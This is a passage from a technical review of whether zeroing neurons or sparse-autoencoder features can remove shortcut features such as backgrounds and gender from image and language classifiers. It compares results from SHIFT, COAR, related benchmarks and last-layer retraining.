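2. Integrated gradients, the method of adding up gradients that Liu and colleagues adapted, estimated how strongly each pixel influenced each neuron.
3. Each neuron's score was its average influence per bird pixel minus its average influence per background pixel. Darbinyan and colleagues ignored the sign of each influence and averaged the score over the training images.
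4. They kept the *N* neurons with the highest scores, discarded the others and fitted a new linear classifier to the Waterbirds training set.

The table shows the results for the ResNet-50, with standard deviations. The autoencoder and the balanced data are explained below.

| Input to the new linear classifier | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 83.1 ± 1.2% | 60.2 ± 1.8% |
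| The 100 neurons with the highest scores | 88.0 ± 0.3% | 67.7 ± 1.3% |
| The 300 highest scores after a random rotation | 81.4 ± 1.1% | 55.8 ± 2.7% |
| Label part of a linear autoencoder | 91.2 ± 0.3% | 78.7 ± 0.3% |
| The 20 highest scores within that part | 93.5 ± 0.1% | 81.0 ± 0.6% |
| All 2,048 neurons, balanced training data | 92.3 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 3.9% |

Keeping the 100 neurons most focused on the bird raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and accuracy by 4.9 points. Worst-group accuracy also improved when keeping other numbers of neurons up to 260, and for RegNetY up to at least 1,000.

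As a control, the random rotation replaces the 2,048 neurons with 2,048 random mixtures of them, much as the 45-degree rotation does in the toy. Selection worked significantly worse after the rotation, at up to about 250 kept units in the ResNet-50 and 150 in RegNetY. The mixtures hold the same information, so selection would have worked equally well if the bird and the background were no more aligned with single neurons than with other directions. This is good evidence for a weak form of premise 1, in which some neurons carry noticeably more of the background than others. A likely reason is that operations such as replacing negative values with zero act on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status during training.

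The separation is far from complete, however. Darbinyan and colleagues estimated an upper bound of 82.9 per cent by fitting the classifier to images from the test set, where backgrounds do not predict the type of bird. Choosing neurons closed only a third of the gap between 60.2 per cent and this bound. The bound applies to one way of fitting a linear classifier and is uncertain by several points, but the remaining gap is much larger than that.

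Much of the shortfall seems to come from linear mixing, as in the rotated toy example. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder, which rewrites the neurons' activations as weighted sums and can reconstruct the originals from them. They trained one part of the new code to predict the type of bird and another to predict the background, while a third held everything else. A classifier that used only the part for the type of bird reached 78.7 per cent accuracy in its worst group. Some of this gain may instead come from the autoencoder's training, which required background labels and gave every group equal weight. Sparse autoencoders are also meant to find better axes than the neurons, but they learn them without such labels.

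On DINOv2, keeping the highest-scoring neurons made the results worse. The scores varied less across neurons than in the ResNet-50, and rotation made much less difference. Most of DINOv2's neurons apparently respond to both bird and background. The three networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't identify why their results differ.

Darbinyan and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier each time, which could change its offset and reweight the remaining neurons, so their experiment is not pure test-time zeroing. Zeroing the other 1,948 neurons and keeping the old final layer would remove 95 per cent of that layer's inputs without correcting the resulting shift toward one class. The study therefore supports premises 1 and 2 in part, for the ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but doesn't test premise 3. Its networks had also never trained on Waterbirds,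 and a network that had learned the shortcut from biased data might organise its neurons differently.

### Two signals in one feature map

A convolutional network can keep the two signals apart by position and still mix them in every unit. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found this on Dominoes, a data set of images that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph defines the class and the digit is the shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, and measured how each of its last 512 maps depended on the two halves. They replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded the total change in the map, *E*_core, then did the same with the digit to get *E*_spu. The *core effect* is

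*E*_core / (*E*_core + *E*_spu).

A map scores 100 per cent if it depends only on the photograph and zero if it depends only on the digit. The maps scored close to 100 per cent when the digits did not predict the class in training, but their scores clustered around 50 per cent when the digits did, so most maps depended on both. Yet many individual positions within a map scored close to either zero or 100 per cent.

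The network loses this separation when it averages each map down to one number. If a filter responds to the core signal in one half of the image and to the shortcut in the other, its average is (*c* + *s*)/2, which is *u*₁ from the rotated toy up to a constant factor. Zeroing the whole filter removes both signals. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small trained module that weights each position separately for each image. They trained it together with a new final layer on balanced data. The core effect of the network's predictions rose from 69.9 to 95.2 per cent. Retraining only the final layer gave 81.6 per cent.

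That module depends on the shortcut and the intended feature being in different places, and it does not zero neurons. When the shortcut was the colour of the digit to be recognised, the module did about as well as retraining the final layer alone. Zeroing fixed positions would not work on Waterbirds, because the bird's position varies between photographs.

The core effect is also limited as a measure of entanglement because it reflects how much a map changes, whether or not the change affects the score for any class. A filter that responds to every edge would have a core effect near 50 per cent even if the final layer gave it zero weight.

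### When training forms separate subnetworks

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) provides some theory on why the shortcut and the core signal might end up in different neurons. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and in one version of the task, the label is the product of the values at certain "core" positions. The shortcut is the product of the values at a smaller set of other positions, which makes it easier to learn, and it agrees with the label with probability *λ*. In networks with 100 hidden neurons trained on such data, some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut positions and others on the core positions.

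Their analysis explains this in stages:

1. The simpler shortcut produces a larger gradient at the start, so some neurons learn it first.
2. The best these neurons can do is to output ln(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)) in the direction of the shortcut. With *λ* = 0.95 this is ln 19, as in the toy classifier.
3. The shortcut now accounts for most labels, so the gradient that teaches the other neurons the core feature shrinks to 4*λ*(1 − *λ*) of its normal size, or 19 per cent when *λ* = 0.95. They learn the core feature, but slowly.
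4. The shortcut neurons don't switch to it. If a neuron's weights on the core positions are small enough compared with those on the shortcut positions, the gradient on its core weights is zero.

When the correlation is strong, the shortcut neurons keep large weights even after the network has learned the core feature, but their weights shrink when *λ* is around 0.6. Qiu and colleagues also found separate core and shortcut neurons in a four-layer network on a related task, where core neurons in one layer get their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

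Repair by zeroing requires this separation, but the theory assumes much of it. The core feature and the shortcut occupy different input positions, and the later stages of the analysis start from a network that has already split into two parts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that proving the parts stay separate would be difficult. They also note that in real text the two kinds of feature can depend on the same words.

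For images, they looked for the same division by retraining the final layer of a ResNet-50 twice on balanced data, once to predict the class and once to predict the shortcut. They then counted the neurons with large weights in each case. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the overlap expected between two sets of the same sizes drawn independently at random from 2,048 neurons.

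| Data set | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | In both sets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The overlap is small, but no smaller than chance would produce, and specialised neurons should overlap less than that. It is therefore weak evidence for the separate subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues infer from it. The counts mostly reflect how few of the available neurons each classifier used. A neuron missing from the shortcut list may still carry the shortcut, because when several neurons carry the same signal, a classifier can use only some of them. This may be why Qiu and colleagues found separate neurons on Dominoes while Chew and Wang found mixed ones.

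Training also affects how selective neurons are. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They measured selectivity on data where the shortcut does not predict the label, comparing each neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes. Higher learning rates made neurons more selective for the true class on average. Networks trained at these rates also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed whole neurons and filters.

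Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes. Large training steps quickly make the network very confident while it still relies on the shortcut, so its errors on minority examples dominate the loss and push it away from the shortcut. These networks were already more robust before any neurons were removed, so zeroing may be least necessary in the networks best suited to it.

Training can assign a behaviour to neurons chosen in advance. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons in each layer for memorisation and activated each of them only for particular training images. Removing the reserved neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 training images from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent, while test accuracy rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. The same idea might work for a shortcut, but an engineer repairing a finished network doesn't have the control over training that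 it requires.

### Shortcuts spread over many layers

If separate shortcut units exist, they may be spread across several layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They divided image networks into six blocks, from the first layer (block 0) to the final linear layer (block 5), and compared training on clean data, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label, with training on skewed data, where it nearly always does.

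Their method is *counterfactual retraining*. Two networks start with the same weights and train side by side, one on clean images and the other on skewed versions of the same images. The two networks share some blocks, which learn only from the first network's data. The other blocks of the second network learn from the skewed data and adapt to the shared blocks as they go. The researchers also ran the reverse arrangement, with shared blocks from a skewed network and the rest trained on clean data. This gives two measures for a block, or for a group of blocks:

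- *Encoding* is how far the error falls below that of a fully skewed network when the block comes from a clean network and the others train on skewed data.
- *Forgetting* is how far the error rises above that of a fully clean network when the block comes from a skewed network and the others train on clean data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov measured errors on clean test images and expressed both quantities as a percentage of the total difference between the skewed and clean networks. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with a digit blended into one corner as the shortcut. The clean network's error was 4.3 per cent and the skewed network's was 25.3 per cent. The "added" columns show the increase from adding each block to all the earlier ones.

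| Block | Encoding, alone | Encoding, added | Forgetting, alone | Forgetting, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 26.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 76.1% |

In this network and the three other architectures, no single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. The blocks' separate encoding figures add up to 144 per cent, so their contributions overlap. Their forgetting figures add up to only 11 per cent, because five blocks trained on clean data can largely make up for one that was not.

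In general, earlier blocks encoded the shortcut and later ones lost the core features, but the exact location depended on the shortcut. In the ResNet-18, block 3 contributed most to encoding the corner digits, while block 4 contributed most to encoding the Waterbirds backgrounds and gender in CelebA.

The forgetting figures give some support to premise 3. The first five blocks together account for only 24 per cent of the extra error, so most of the core information in this network is still present at the last hidden layer. However, using that information required a new final layer trained on clean data, and zeroing neurons leaves the old final layer in place.

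Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced whole blocks, not single units, so their results don't show whether zeroing a few units would remove a shortcut. A shortcut could be spread over three blocks, with one unit in block 2 detecting blue, one in block 3 combining blue with ripples, and one in block 4 responding to water, yet zeroing the block 4 unit would remove it. Conversely, a shortcut could sit entirely in one block but involve every unit there, so that zeroing a few of them would achieve little. The other blocks also adapt to each replacement during training, so the method measures how readily a network learns a shortcut with a given block in place. An engineer who zeroes units in a finished network needs to know how much that network depends on them.

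A behaviour can be spread across layers and still be concentrated in a few units, as memorisation of mislabelled images shows. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the retrained network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong training labels, so no single one of those layers was necessary for memorising them. Yet zeroing about five units was often enough to change the network's answer for one of these images. However, they chose the units separately for each image, whereas a shortcut affects thousands of images at once.

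For shortcuts, the best evidence that a small set of units can be enough is still COAR's repair of the Waterbirds network. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, searched for such sets in a different way. They froze an ordinarily trained network and gave every neuron and filter before the final classifier an on/off switch. Training adjusted only the switches, to achieve two goals:

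- The network should classify well when rare groups count as much as common ones.
- A second classifier, attached to the last hidden layer, should learn as little as possible about the shortcut.

De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the resulting networks relied less on the shortcut and were competitive with leading debiasing methods, with the remaining weights unchanged. The search used the original biased training set, but it needed a shortcut label for each image. This result is evidence against Nahon and colleagues' pessimism about zeroing whole units, although their argument concerned only the last hidden layer and the switches also covered earlier layers.

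Finding a set of units whose removal improves robustness does not show that the shortcut sits in separate neurons. In the rotated toy example, zeroing *u*₂ raises worst-group accuracy from 30.9 to 50 per cent although both units are thoroughly mixed. A search over thousands of units covers far more combinations, so it can more easily find one that works because the remaining units' shortcut contributions happen to cancel. Such a repair could work well on familiar images but fail when the background changes in a new way, because the remaining units would still respond to the background.

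## Zeroing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

When single neurons respond to both the shortcut and core features, an engineer can look for patterns across neurons that separate the two better, then zero the shortcut's pattern instead. A sparse autoencoder learns recurring patterns from a layer's activations, without labels, by representing each activation as a sum of a few of them. Zeroing one pattern changes many neurons at once, most of them only slightly.

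### From activations to a code and back

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations, written as a vector *x*, into a longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero on any one input. The decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

*x̂* = *b* + the sum of *fᵢvᵢ*,

where *b* is a constant vector and each *vᵢ* is a direction that usually involves many neurons. Researchers call each element of this code a *feature*. Training leaves the original network alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to lower the average over many stored activations of

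‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × the sum of |*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second makes activity costly, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features.

This loss does not guarantee that the shortcut gets its own feature. Suppose water and a waterbird each add a vector of length 1 to the activations, at right angles to each other. Representing a waterbird on water with two separate features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the second term, while a single feature pointing halfway between the two vectors adds √2, or about 1.41. If nearly all the waterbirds in the autoencoder's training data are on water, merging the two features can give a lower total loss. An autoencoder trained on varied data is less likely to merge them than one trained on the biased data set.

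Zeroing works as the argument requires when the code separates the two signals. In the rotated toy classifier, a feature along the direction (1, −1)/√2 carries only *s*. Zeroing that feature gives 84.1 per cent accuracy in every group, which zeroing either or both of the two units could not achieve.

However, most autoencoders don't allow negative activations, so a real autoencoder might need one feature for *s* = +1 and another for *s* = −1. Zeroing only the first would leave every example with *s* = −1 unchanged, including those in the minority group, where accuracy would stay at 30.9 per cent.

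To return the edited activations to the network, the engineer can replace *x* with the decoder's output, but this also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes another method, adding the reconstruction error back so that the network receives *x* minus the contributions of the zeroed features. The network then behaves exactly as before when nothing is zeroed, so any change in accuracy must come from the zeroing. But any trace of the shortcut in the error also remains. In Pythia-70M, the error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

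Both options subtract a feature along its decoder direction *vᵢ*. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Barbalau, Paduraru and colleagues (2025) question whether that is the right direction to remove. They propose instead to project out of the activations the directions given by the encoder's weights, which determine what a feature responds to.

### Fifty-five neurons against fifty-five features

The most direct comparison of neurons and features comes from a method called SHIFT, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced. It repairs the Pythia-70M classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier is linear and reads activations from near the end of the model, averaged over the words of the biography. SHIFT works in five steps:

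1. Train autoencoders on ordinary text, for the model's word embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer.
2. Estimate with integrated gradients how much each feature affects the classifier's confidence in the training labels, and keep those with the largest effects. This left 67.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".
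4. Zero the irrelevant features.
5. Optionally, fit the linear classifier again on the same biased training set, with those features still at zero.

No step uses labels that separate gender from profession. For comparison, the researchers did use such labels to pick the 55 neurons, and separately the 55 features, that contributed most to predicting gender. All results below come from the balanced set.

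| Removed from the classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features, judged irrelevant by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same 55 features, then refitting | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
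| Nothing, but trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Zeroing features came much closer to the result of training on balanced data than removing neurons did. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. The 89.0 per cent result for features came after refitting the classifier, which the researchers did not do for neurons, so the neurons' 41.5 per cent should be compared with 62.9 and 76.0 per cent instead.

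The neurons had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers selected them using balanced labels and fixed them at their means, but set the features to zero. Fixing a unit at its mean usually disrupts the model less than zeroing it, but the difference is probably small for features, since a feature that is inactive on most words has a mean close to zero.

In other ways, the comparison put neurons at a disadvantage. Removing 55 features is not equivalent to removing 55 neurons. Removing a feature can change every coordinate of a layer, but only at the words that activate the feature, while removing a neuron fixes a single coordinate at every word. On a grammar task in the same study, fewer than 100 elements of the feature-based description accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Fifty-five neurons may therefore be too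 few, and a fairer test would remove whatever number works best for each method.

The selection rule was also weak. It picked the units that contributed most to predicting gender, whether or not they also helped to predict the profession. When applied to features, the same rule gave a worst-group accuracy 13 points lower than removing the features people chose. So the neuron result is not an upper limit on what removing 55 neurons can achieve, although *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls it a "skyline". A search that scored neurons by their effect on the worst group, as COAR does for filters, might find a better set.

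The kind of neuron matters too. The experiment didn't include the hidden units inside the MLPs. Unlike the coordinates the experiment used, each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which is a reason to expect hidden units to correspond more closely to single properties.

The gap was wider on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. Mean-ablating 43 neurons lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2 to 5.6 per cent, while zeroing 43 features that people judged irrelevant raised it to 50.0 per cent. The results are good evidence that removing features works better than removing the same number of neurons chosen by this rule, but weaker evidence of how well removing neurons could work with a better rule and a free choice of number.

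Features were also easier to interpret than neurons. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of individual units on a scale from 0 to 100. The features most relevant to the biographies averaged 81.5, and the most relevant neurons averaged 36.0. The team had planned to run SHIFT on neurons as well, but gave up because people could make sense of almost none of them. An engineer may be able to choose which features to remove by inspecting them, without the labels needed to choose neurons.

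### How much of the repair was deleting words

A post on the forum LessWrong, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task is too easy to be very informative. Zeroing only the 10 features in the embedding autoencoder gave 85.6 per cent profession accuracy and 72.3 per cent worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from zeroing all 55.

At the embedding, the model has not yet combined any words, so each word always produces the same vector. Zeroing an embedding feature that responds to "she" is therefore nearly the same as deleting "she" from the text. Every word has some value on every coordinate of the embedding, so setting one coordinate to a fixed value cannot delete a word, which may partly explain why zeroing neurons worked poorly.

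The post's author then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new linear classifier without using the autoencoder. With activations from layer 1, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with refitting. With activations from layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier uses, accuracy was only 86.5 per cent. Deleting words works better here than it did for De-Arteaga and colleagues on the full data set, but telling professors from nurses is easier than sorting people into 28 occupations.

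A reply to the post accepts the main criticism but points out that deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut in advance, while inspecting features can reveal a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

Some of the evidence comes from features that can reflect more than a single word. In the same post, zeroing only the features outside the embedding still gave 84 per cent accuracy, and 58.5 per cent in the worst group. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a single TopK autoencoder, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They applied it to the residual stream of layer 4, where attention has already mixed information from different words. Zeroing its gender features raised profession accuracy from 59 to 90 per cent, slightly more than SHIFT achieved with autoencoders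 throughout the model.

### One per cent of the features in an image classifier

The main evidence for images comes from Ahsan and colleagues, who applied the idea to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and to a ResNet-50. They trained an autoencoder on each network's last hidden layer, using activations from the biased training images. Then they correlated every feature with the presence of the shortcut in a small set of labelled images. They zeroed the 1 per cent of features with the highest correlations and passed the decoder's output to the unchanged final layer.

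The labelled set had equal numbers of images from each group, so a feature that responds only to the class should not correlate with the shortcut. Using images from a single class has the same benefit and worked almost as well.

With 25 labelled images per group, zeroing raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.9 to 83.3 per cent and its mean accuracy over the groups from 82.7 to 90.8 per cent. On ISIC, where the shortcut is the coloured patch, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5 to 74.9 per cent and mean accuracy from 71.6 to 83.0 per cent. The table compares the worst-group accuracy from zeroing with that of two methods that retrain. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits the final layer on images with group labels, and SUBG trains on equal numbers of images from each group.

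| Network and data | Labels per group | Original | Features zeroed | DFR | SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 25 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 200 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 25 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 200 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 58.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 25 | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
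| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 200 | 20.2% | 50.3% | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 25 | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 200 | 38.6% | 58.9% | 66.1% | 66.5% |

Zeroing needed few labels, because estimating a correlation takes far less data than training a new final layer. On the ResNet-50, its lead over DFR nearly disappeared at 200 labels per group. Each test group has only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. On AlexNet, both retraining methods had higher worst-group accuracy than zeroing on Waterbirds at every label count, and on ISIC with 100 or more labels per group. With zeroing, AlexNet's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds never rose much above 50%, so its autoencoder features probably separate bird from background less well than the ResNet-50's do.

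It is unclear how much of the gain came from zeroing, because the autoencoder's output differs from the original activations even when no features are zeroed. The sparsity penalty shrinks features towards zero, and weak signals may disappear altogether. Either effect could shift the balance between the classes or weaken the shortcut. Ahsan and colleagues use the original network as their baseline and report no separate result for the obvious control, which is to pass the activations through the autoencoder with nothing zeroed.

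Some evidence suggests that the control would matter. In Darbinyan and colleagues' work on Waterbirds, an autoencoder alone raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points, although it was linear and trained with background labels. Reconstruction can also do harm. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leaving out the reconstruction error in Pythia-70M's residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The Waterbirds result is hard to explain without such a control. The method zeroes only features that are more active when the shortcut is present. If "present" means water, those features should be mostly inactive for waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, and zeroing them should hardly affect those images. If it means land, the same problem arises for landbirds on water. The paper doesn't specify which background it counted or give results for each group. The 41-point gain on ISIC is much easier to attribute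 to zeroing, because the worst group there consists of malignant lesions with a patch, and patch features are active on those images.

Accuracy stayed level until more than 70 per cent of the features had been zeroed, which Ahsan and colleagues take as a sign that the code stably separates shortcut and core features. But many features in a sparse autoencoder may never activate. In the autoencoders for Pythia-70M, only 12 to 45 per cent of the features were active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. Zeroing inactive features changes nothing, so a code with many of them would also produce a long plateau.

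### Whether zeroing neurons directly would be catastrophic

Ahsan and colleagues claim that muting the network's own neurons would be catastrophic, but they report no experiment that tests this. An easy test would be to correlate each of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50's last hidden layer with the shortcut and zero the 20 most correlated, keeping everything else the same.

This is wrong as a general claim. COAR's repair of the Waterbirds network is a clear counterexample because it used no autoencoder. Removing 55 neurons from the Pythia classifier also raised accuracy, though by less than zeroing features did. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a similar result for whole components of image transformers. The researchers picked ten components in each model that were associated with location but not with the class of bird, and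 fixed each component's output at its mean. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose significantly in every model, and the average over the groups rose too.

Removing neurons from Gemma cut worst-group accuracy by more than two thirds, which shows that the danger is real in some networks. But overall accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

A more modest case for autoencoders is that they provide more units to choose from. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely they could change CLIP's output by altering one feature or neuron at a time. In the deeper layers, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of features passed their threshold. The proportion for neurons was similar, but there are many more features than neurons. With a quarter of the features from one late layer, they could strongly promote about 550 of 5,000 concepts,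 compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. Suppressing selected features improved results on CelebA, Waterbirds and images with misleading words, and worked best in the middle layers.

Other sparse codes can help. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes each image as a combination of a few named concepts, without a trained autoencoder. Editing this combination raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48 to 60 per cent. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) aims to remove the remaining need for labels in models that combine images and text.

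### Benchmarks that score the removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It either has a language model judge which features are irrelevant, or uses labels to find the features that contribute most to predicting the shortcut. The score is

(accuracy after zeroing − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy),

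measured on balanced data, so 1 means that zeroing did as well as balanced training. By this formula, SHIFT's 55 features in Pythia-70M score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the 55 neurons score 0.44. The formula ignores the worst group.

For Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers relied mainly on profession, so they reversed the test and zeroed profession features to improve the prediction of gender. How strongly a classifier relied on each cue depended on details of its training, such as the number of examples per step. Two studies of the same shortcut in the same model can therefore start with classifiers that rely on it to different degrees.

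Researchers have used the benchmark to compare ways of building autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher scores on Pythia-160M than standard training at every level of sparsity. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that naive bagging, a simple way of combining several autoencoders, did poorly. As a control, *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of such tests, runs the same procedure on principal components, a set of axes that reconstructs the activations perfectly but isn't sparse. Reconstruction error therefore cannot explain any gain they produce.

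However, SCR turns out to be a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it in three ways:

- Repeating the test on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds gave varying scores. Two single runs have to differ by 0.031 with 10 features zeroed, or 0.086 with 500, before the difference is reliable.
- With 500 features zeroed, scores went down as autoencoders trained, as if an untrained one were better. With 10 zeroed, this happened for two of four autoencoders.
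- On artificial activations built from known features, scores with many features zeroed correlated negatively with how well the autoencoder had recovered the true ones.

Chanin concludes that the metric "should not be used to evaluate SAEs".

This also weakens the argument behind zeroing, because if an autoencoder with worse features can score higher, successful removal is weak evidence that the shortcut sits in features of its own. The success plausibly owes much to how the features are selected. Hundreds of features picked using labels, for their contribution to predicting gender, can jointly cover the gender direction even if none of them represents gender by itself. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on a related test, which zeroes the features of one class and checks that classifiers for other classes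 still work.

The scores were also modest. On the Gemma-2-2B autoencoder that Chanin used for repeated runs, zeroing 10 features achieved 17 per cent of the possible improvement, and zeroing 500 achieved 35 per cent.

### Features as direct inputs to a classifier

A classifier that reads the autoencoder's code directly removes the need to decode it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called CircuitLasso. The method averages each feature at one layer over the words of a biography, then fits a linear classifier that predicts the profession from these averages, with a penalty that keeps most weights small. People inspect the features with the largest weights and mark those related to gender. The researchers then zero the marked features and feed the rest of the code into the same classifier. This avoids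 reconstruction error, but it repairs a new classifier instead of the original one.

The table gives their results on the balanced biographies, with profession accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The keyword classifier is a comparison method that uses only how similar a biography is to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure".

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
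| Original classifier | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT, then refitting | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then refitting | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |

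CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT but took 107 seconds instead of 908 on Gemma-2-9B, not counting the time people spent reading features. Yin and colleagues present speed as its main benefit and attribute the small gains in accuracy to working on the code directly.

On both Gemma models, zeroing without refitting did far worse than the keyword classifier, which needs no autoencoder. Failing to zero some gender features doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the original SHIFT experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the repaired classifier's answers matched the person's gender 51.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, but it named the right profession for only 76.0 per cent of people overall and 50.0 per cent in its worst group.

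With four groups of equal size, these three figures imply that accuracy was 50 per cent in one minority group and about 99 per cent in the other. The most natural explanation is that the classifier had come to favour one profession, identifying nearly all of its members and missing many members of the other. The toy classifier does the same when its 0/2 unit is zeroed and its offset is left unchanged. Zeroing had removed most of the reliance on gender, but the final layer's weights and offset were still fitted to inputs that included the gender features.

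## Retraining the last layer after zeroing

Premise 3 can fail even when premises 1 and 2 hold, because the old last layer may combine the remaining signals badly. Retraining that layer after SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points without restoring any zeroed feature. But if retraining helps this much, zeroing may be unnecessary.

### Core features that survive ordinary training

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network that relies on the background to classify birds still learns what the birds look like. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary composites of bird and background and on birds against plain grey.

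| Training images | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a mismatched background did almost as well on grey backgrounds as the one trained only on them. It could recognise the birds, but the background overrode that information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a composite are close to the sum of the separate scores for the bird and the background, much like the toy classifier's *c* + 1.5*s*.

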